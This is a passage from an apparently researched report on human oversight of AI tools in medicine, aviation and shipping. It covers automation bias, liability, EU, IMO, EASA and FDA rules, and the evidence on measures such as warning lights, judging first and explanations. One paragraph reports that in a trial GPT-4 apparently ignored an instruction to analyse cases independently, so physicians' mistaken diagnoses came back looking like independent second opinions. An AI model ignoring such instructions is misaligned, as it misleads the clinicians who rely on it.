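For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee the algorithms. In Green's reading, the experimental evidence mostly shows that they cannot. People follow bad advice, reject good advice, and do not reliably improve when they are given explanations of the advice. Green argues that requiring oversight therefore creates a false sense of security. Adding a person to the process lets an agency justify adopting a flawed tool when it otherwise could not. If the tool later does harm, the agency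 and the vendor can blame that person.

Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review the case before the agency could go ahead.

One reply from defenders of human oversight is that the evidence against it doesn't apply to every setting. Green wrote about government decisions, such as who gets bail or benefits, where the official may never learn whether a decision was right. A ship's officer can often check by looking out of the window. Physicians given poor advice about complex sepsis patients often chose good treatments anyway, and in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, people who were better than the AI at a task usually improved on it. So the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too general, though it holds for many of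 the arrangements researchers have tested.

Another reply is that catching errors is only one of a human's jobs. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list several others, including keeping things going when the system fails, explaining a decision to the person it affects, and slowing the process down. A physician who never corrects the AI may still be the only one who can tell a patient why they are getting a drug. This is a good reason to keep a physician involved, but it does not make the prescription safer. Crootof and colleagues warn lawmakers against adding a human without deciding which job that person should do.

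A third group accepts that much oversight is ineffective and tries to identify remedies. Sterz, Baum and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that an overseer needs power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Their list overlaps with the five conditions but puts more emphasis on the overseer's own state, since a tired officer might have time, information and authority and still fail.

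Green's remedy holds up against all of these replies. Anyone who believes that oversight can work should not object to showing that it does in the case at hand, and the five tests are one way to do so. The main disagreement is about what to do in the meantime with a tool that already helps people but whose oversight nobody has tested. Withdrawing it could do more harm than keeping it in use with a weak check, particularly where the alternative is an unaided operator who errs more often.

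### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When a system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame even though they had limited control over the failure, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France 447.

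In the second example, the pilots had full control of the aircraft but no clear account of what was wrong. An operator can have physical control and still have little idea what to do with it. It is more useful to ask how much of the outcome the person could have changed with the time, information and training they had. Accident investigators often ask this. The *Manawanui* inquiry, for example, looked beyond human error to training and supervision. Courts, employers and newspapers may stop at the finding of human error.

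There is a case for holding a named person responsible, because it gives that person a motive to check and gives an injured patient someone to question. But Mosier and colleagues' research on pilots found mixed evidence that accountability improves checking, and a motive does little for someone who has no time to check.

Utah's renewal pilot comes close to Elish's description. Drug Topics (2026) reports that in later phases, Doctronic's AI will decide alone but a Doctronic physician will still appear as the prescriber. That physician will have had no chance to judge the prescription. The company has reportedly acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for problems the system causes. This helps injured patients, who can claim against a company as well as an individual, but it leaves the physicians liable for decisions they did not make.

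The contract for the acne pilot, Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), places more responsibility on Nolla, the company that can change the software. Nolla is "fully responsible" for monitoring the system, and its terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's outputs.

How courts would apply ordinary malpractice law is still unclear. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the health law professor Michelle Mello says that courts have not decided whether the company behind a prescribing AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Utah has also relaxed one of the usual sanctions by agreeing not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic, according to *Utah's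 Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

There is some evidence of how jurors might judge physicians who receive advice from an AI tool. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, physicians who followed it faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting it and giving the standard dose did not similarly reduce the risk.

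The participants were members of the public reading short scenarios, so real trials might go differently. If they don't, physicians take the greatest legal risk when they notice something unusual about a patient and depart from standard care against the tool's advice. Yet this is when a human check is supposed to be most valuable, because the physician may know something the tool does not.

### What the rules require

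The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The two articles set no minimum time for a review, although "necessary support" could include time, and they do not protect overseers from being penalised for overriding the system.

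These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, including many medical devices.

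A model already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a private hospital could buy a new copy in 2029 without Article 14 applying to it. The amendment also weakened a general duty on training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft or ships' equipment, which have their own safety laws. For aviation, the European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules. The European aviation regulator, EASA, set out how this might work in proposal 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. EASA (2026), a conference paper from September 2026, still describes it as a proposal, so it is not binding.

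The paper states that a human placed "in the loop" also needs a workable role, with training, alerts, and means of override and recovery. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This question is the closest the paper comes to requiring that the human have enough time to act, since a role in which a pilot must diagnose a fault in five seconds is not realistic.

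EASA would also let some AI tools used by aviation organisations skip formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. Here a human check lowers the standard of proof for the tool, which is what Green warns about. Requiring full and independent verification is a strong safeguard if regulators enforce it, and the physician who checks six letters in forty would not meet that requirement.

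Under the International Maritime Organization (IMO) code for autonomous ships, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board. The IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July as a voluntary code. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

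Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, analysed an advanced draft because the final text was not yet public in June. The draft required human oversight and control, human-centred design, and a minimum number of people aboard. Friedman sees a contradiction between these requirements and the draft's definition of an autonomous ship as one whose systems can operate without human help. The two can be reconciled if the human supervises without approving each action, but only if one person can supervise all the ships assigned to them. Friedman mentions no limit on the number of ships and no required response time. Without these, the master, who has overall responsibility, could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

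US guidance addresses time pressure most directly. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) does not exempt software for time-critical decisions from regulation as a medical device. One reason it gives is that urgency increases automation bias. For exempt software, it recommends telling clinicians what data the tool needs, how its developers built and tested it, which patients they tested it on, and which data are missing or unexpected for the current patient.

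The FDA's guidance is not binding. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency moved the time limit from one criterion to another but still did not define when a decision counts as time-critical. A larger gap is that the guidance concerns the software's intended use, while the time available depends on the hospital. A tool that drafts routine letters is not time-critical by design, but it becomes so when a manager sets a quota of 40 an hour, which the guidance does not cover.

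The FDA's position may also matter in Utah. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device, since a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The guidance suggests that it is, because the system uses photographs of the patient's face and the FDA treats software that analyses images for a medical purpose as a device.

The table compares the four sets of rules. The row for ships rests on the IMO's announcement and Friedman's account of the draft.

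| | Time | Information | Competence | Authority | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Only as "support" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| IMO code (voluntary) | No figure given | In general terms | Crew numbers, not skill | Yes, for the master | No |
| EASA framework (proposed) | Through a "realistic" role | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| FDA guidance (non-binding) | Yes, for the intended use | Yes, in detail | Assumed | Yes | No |

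Older laws cover part of the last column. Under SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea, a shipowner may not prevent the master from making decisions the master judges necessary for safety. EU aviation law protects staff who report their own honest mistakes, except in cases such as gross negligence. But the shipping rule names only the master, not a junior officer at a screen ashore, and the aviation rule covers reporting a mistake, not overruling a machine that turns out to have been right. Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance similarly protects a physician who misses a quota because ten of the letters needed rewriting.

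## Measures tested for keeping human judgement active

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial, physicians trained in AI still did worse when the advice contained planted errors. Researchers have also tried more specific measures, including warning lights and practice with a tool that fails.

A useful measure raises *d* (corrections of wrong advice) in the formula for team accuracy without raising *u* (rejections of correct advice) so much that the gain disappears. It also has to fit within the time the operator has. Few of the experiments recorded *d*, *u* and the time taken.

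### Signals of when to doubt

An operator who can't check every recommendation could concentrate on the doubtful ones if they were marked. Qazi and colleagues tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a percentage and a traffic light for each case.

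The accuracy figure gives physicians a realistic starting point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system among the possible remedies for automation bias. The traffic light is specific to each case. According to the trial's registration, three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating set the colour. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, the last of which was also the model physicians were supposed to be checking. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant all three models were fully confident.

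Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. In the 2025 trial, flawed recommendations had lowered scores by about 14 points, so the cues may recover around half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The cues take seconds to read, but a hospital would have to run three models on every case. Physicians saw the traffic light and the accuracy figure together, so the effect of each is unknown.

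The light can be wrong, and a green light on bad advice is more dangerous than a red light on good advice. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors, and a physician with no warning light corrects 40 of them. With a light that turns red for 60 of the errors, the physician corrects 36 of those 60. If they check the other 40 as carefully as before, they correct another 16, for a total of 52. If they stop checking whenever the light isn't red, they correct only 36, fewer than the 40 they corrected without a light.

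The trial may have overstated how reliable the light would be in a hospital. Language models may detect errors fairly easily when a researcher has written them into a recommendation. When GPT-5.1 makes an error on its own, the other two models may make the same one if they were trained on similar material, and all three could then be confident in the same wrong answer. The strict rule for green offers some protection, because the light turns orange if even one model is uncertain.

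A needless warning can also push people towards a worse choice. Zhang and colleagues tested a tool that advises pilots on diversions and marks slightly wet runways in red. Pilots who saw the same data without colours mentioned the wet runways briefly or not at all. Many of those who saw the red found it hard to ignore, even though they considered the runways safe. One pilot, who looked at a less suitable airport as a result, said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good".

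*When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) tested a confidence rating, based on the actual difficulty of the situation, in a simple simulation of avoiding collisions at sea. Participants used a highly reliable aid that sometimes displayed this rating with its recommendation. They passed other ships at a greater distance when they followed the aid, but the rating did not make them follow it more often overall or manoeuvre more safely. This may be because the aid was rarely wrong, which left little room for improvement. A confidence rating may also be too vague to act on, since it doesn't tell an officer what to check.

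### Support without a ready answer

A tool can instead help operators prepare for a decision and leave the choice to them. Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of their diversion adviser, each with eight professional pilots. Every version included a table of nearby airports that listed their runways, weather and facilities, and the fuel the aircraft would have left on arrival.

The researchers designed one scenario to expose over-reliance. About an hour before landing in Hamburg, pilots learned that a power cut had closed the airport. Hanover is the usual alternative, and the AI's evaluation favoured it. But Hanover was filling up with other flights diverted from Hamburg. The AI had no traffic data, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what was in the table. They counted pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic as over-reliant.

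| Version | What the AI added to the table | Over-reliant pilots |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Up to three recommended airports, with coloured warnings, once an emergency began | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | Coloured warnings in normal flight and in an emergency, but no recommendations | 4 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | Coloured warnings in normal flight, then recommendations in an emergency | 3 of 8 |

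The groups are very small. The gap between one pilot and six is unlikely to be chance, so the study gives some evidence that recommendations cause over-reliance. The evidence that hints reduce it is much weaker, because a gap as large as six against three would appear about one time in six even if adding hints to recommendations made no difference. The counts also come from only one of the three scenarios. In the other two, nearly all the pilots chose the same airport whichever version they had.

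The pilots' comments while deciding support the idea behind the design. Only two pilots in the recommendations group avoided Hanover because of traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations in order to think for themselves.

The hints did not slow pilots down. After an engine failure, pilots with any version of the AI decided about 85 to 120 seconds sooner than those without AI. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although this difference could be due to chance. Many had already picked an airport for such an emergency during normal flight, so they needed the recommendation only to confirm their plan.

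This advantage shrank when events interrupted the preparation. Pilots who had spent several minutes securing a failed engine had to work out their position again, and plans for an urgent landing were of little use when Hamburg airport closed. The method also requires pilots to keep using the display when nothing is wrong.

The best result in the Hamburg scenario came from the version without AI. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the most valuable feature was the quick overview of information they would otherwise collect from several sources. For some decisions, a well-organised table may provide much of the benefit of a decision aid without suggesting an answer.

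### Judging before seeing the advice

Some of the pilots wanted the system to withhold its recommendation until they had made up their own minds. One compared this to a captain who keeps quiet about a preferred airport so the first officer thinks independently. Designs that interrupt quick acceptance in this way are called *cognitive forcing*.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an influential early test with 199 online participants. Each participant saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing it, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient.

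| | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but participants without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed because *d* and *u* both rose and their effects nearly cancelled out. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Forcing would still be worthwhile in a job where accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

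The three kinds of forcing did not differ measurably. Participants found them more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately. People who liked or trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose a design by staff preference might pick the one that leaves staff most exposed to errors.

Later tests have had mixed results. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomized experiment in which trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Those who decided before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to copy it when it was misleading, and the benefit came mainly in those cases. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people assessing psychiatric patients'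 risk of violence. The methods were least effective for participants who do not enjoy demanding thought.

Physicians may gain nothing from judging first when the AI's advice is good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 with no planted errors. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85%, compared with 82% for those who judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Judging first also took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding physicians who didn't follow the instructions.

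In the same trial, physicians who answered before consulting the AI pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. A physician who shares a mistaken diagnosis may therefore get it back as an apparently independent second opinion. A safer design would hide the physician's answer until the AI has finished its own analysis.

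Judging first is also unsuitable for some urgent decisions. A 30-second wait would take half of a 60-second time budget, and an officer who has committed to a turn may be as reluctant to abandon it as the people in Berger and colleagues' data were to change their first opinion.

### Explanations

An explanation should let the operator see where the tool's reasoning goes wrong. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they were easier to check than the original problem was to solve. For example, if a collision display recommends a turn because "the tanker will pass half a mile astern", an officer can quickly compare that with the radar. But if a model flags a patient because of "a pattern in the blood results", a physician may have to repeat the whole diagnosis to find out whether the pattern means anything.

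Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's diagnoses in a study of 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI. The others saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct.

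| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results. Radiologists accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with a single diagnosis (last column), but accepted right answers more often when they could read the reasoning. The explanation therefore seems to have reduced needless overruling rather than improved error detection, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians identify errors. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so that group received better advice.

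The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this excluded many cases where advice could make a difference. Comparisons of wrong answers are also uncertain because the formats failed on different cases, and step-by-step reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis in only four of the 20 cases.

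The ranked list did worst, although physicians are used to considering several possible diagnoses. In three of the 20 cases, the correct diagnosis was on the list but not at the top. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so physicians stop looking for others. That wouldn't explain why they so often chose the first option. They may have treated the ranking as a recommendation.

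*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents explanations for a ship collision-avoidance system that compare the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative. The system gives each possible manoeuvre penalties for, among other things, collision risk, breaking the rules of the road, and departing from the planned course and speed, then proposes the one with the lowest total. The explanation names the penalty that the proposed manoeuvre reduces most compared with the alternative.

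Suppose a large turn scores 2 for collision risk and 3 for leaving the planned course, while a small turn scores 6 and 1. The system proposes the large turn because its total is lower, 5 instead of 7. The explanation includes the fact that the large turn passes further from the other ship, but leaves out that the small turn stays closer to the planned course. Explanations of this kind are built to give only reasons for the system's choice, but an officer deciding whether to overrule it would also want the best reason against it.

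Four experienced mariners watched videos of four encounters and decided whether to accept the system's proposed manoeuvre. They generally liked the explanations and found the alternatives useful, especially with several ships nearby. They were less sure that the information was enough for their decision, and their answers suggested that the explanations added to their workload. In one encounter, three of the four rejected the proposal because they wanted to contact the other vessels and agree on a different manoeuvre. The system could not do this, so a better explanation of its penalties would not have resolved their objection.

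The study had no comparison group, and participants could pause and rewind the videos. The study is useful for designing explanations, but it doesn't measure whether they improve decisions. Jose and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand, since one participant barely looked at the explanations in a simple encounter where the proposed path was self-explanatory.

### Buying time for the operator

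When an operator has too little time, the system could act cautiously while they catch up. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for such a fallback on small autonomous vessels, covering the time between an alert and a remote operator taking control.

After an alert, software finds the open water in a camera image and draws up to 15 short paths across it. A vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, selects one or keeps the vessel where it is. The vessel moves slowly along the selected path, and the operator can override it with a joystick at any time. The system cannot change the voyage plan. The model is meant to recognise dangers that depend on meaning, such as a flag warning of divers below.

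The researchers tested the models' choices on 40 harbour scenes involving fires, diver flags, people overboard or warning signs. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene. The best model took about 16 seconds and chose an acceptable option in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always staying put and 50% for always taking the path furthest to starboard. Two faster models took six or seven seconds and scored 55% and 60%.

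These differences are imprecise because the test had only 40 scenes, and even the best model made a choice that the raters did not accept in about a third of the scenes. The models had most trouble with diver flags, which are small and easily mistaken for buoys. Sometimes the models missed the danger but still gave sensible-sounding advice, such as slowing down and keeping clear. An operator who read only that advice might think the system had recognised the divers.

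The team also ran the whole sequence five times on a real vessel. Someone raised the alert by hand, the model chose a path in about 30 seconds, and an operator then took over and docked safely. The runs showed that the parts work together, but the researchers did not compare operators with and without the fallback, so the runs don't show whether it improves operators' decisions.

At 5 knots, the vessel would travel about 77 metres during the 30-second delay, compared with 15 metres at 1 knot. The manoeuvre would have come too late for participants in Veitch and colleagues' experiment who had a 20-second window. Slowing down immediately and then choosing a path would usually allow more time, although a large cargo ship cannot slow down nearly as quickly as a small harbour vessel.

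A fallback also adds another mode for the operator to misunderstand. Operators in the five runs wanted the display to always make it obvious whether they or the system had control, which the *Manawanui*'s crew did not know.

### Practice with a tool that fails

An operator who uses an accurate tool may go months without noticing an error. If the tool is wrong once in 200 cases, a physician who sees ten cases a day will encounter an error about once every 20 working days and may not notice it. A simulator session can present several errors in an hour and show the physician which ones they accepted.

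Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this kind of training in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), with older automation. They taught 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid could make mistakes. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, but still not all of it. The experiment was too small to determine reliably whether the extra checking reduced commission errors.

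Just telling people about errors can also help somewhat, although in Skitka's experiment it reduced only commission errors. Training with failures might have the same limitation if every practice failure is a wrong recommendation. To help operators avoid omission errors, some exercises should include dangers that the tool doesn't flag.

Training that exposes operators to the tool's errors takes staff time and a simulator. Unlike a forced wait, it doesn't impose a delay during an emergency, though the extra checking it encourages will still take time. A trainee who has just seen five errors in an hour may also start rejecting good advice. Instructors can reduce that risk by explaining how often the real tool fails and by including plenty of correct recommendations. Short experiments don't measure how long the extra caution lasts once the operator returns to a tool that is nearly always right.

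*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) recommends realistic simulators for training the operators of autonomous vessels. A company with such a simulator could train some officers with planted failures and others without them, then test both groups some months later.

### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the six measures by the strength of the evidence that they help operators when the tool is wrong or time is short. A measure can rank low because nobody has run the right test, so a low rank does not mean it will fail.

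| Rank | Measure | Main evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signals of when to doubt | Gain in a randomized trial with 72 physicians, but no effect in a ship simulation | Less checking when the signal is wrongly reassuring |
| 2 | Judging first | Less copying of wrong advice in two experiments, but no benefit in a third | Extra time and more rejection of good advice |
| 3 | Explanations | Less over-reliance when checking is easy, but no better error detection than a single diagnosis among radiologists | Reading time and workload |
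| 4 | Practice with failures | More checking in an experiment with 24 people | Training time and possible distrust |
| 5 | Support without a ready answer | Fewer over-reliant pilots than with recommendations, but only eight per group | Attention during normal operation |
| 6 | Buying time | Five successful runs, with no measurement of operators' decisions | Possible mode confusion and a poor automatic choice |

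The order of the top two measures is debatable. Judging first has succeeded in more experiments, but those involved meal photographs and teaching plans. Signals rank first here because they improved physicians' work on realistic cases with planted errors, which is much closer to the problem hospitals need to solve. A second trial could easily change the ranking if it used the AI's natural errors and reported separately what physicians did when the light was wrongly green.
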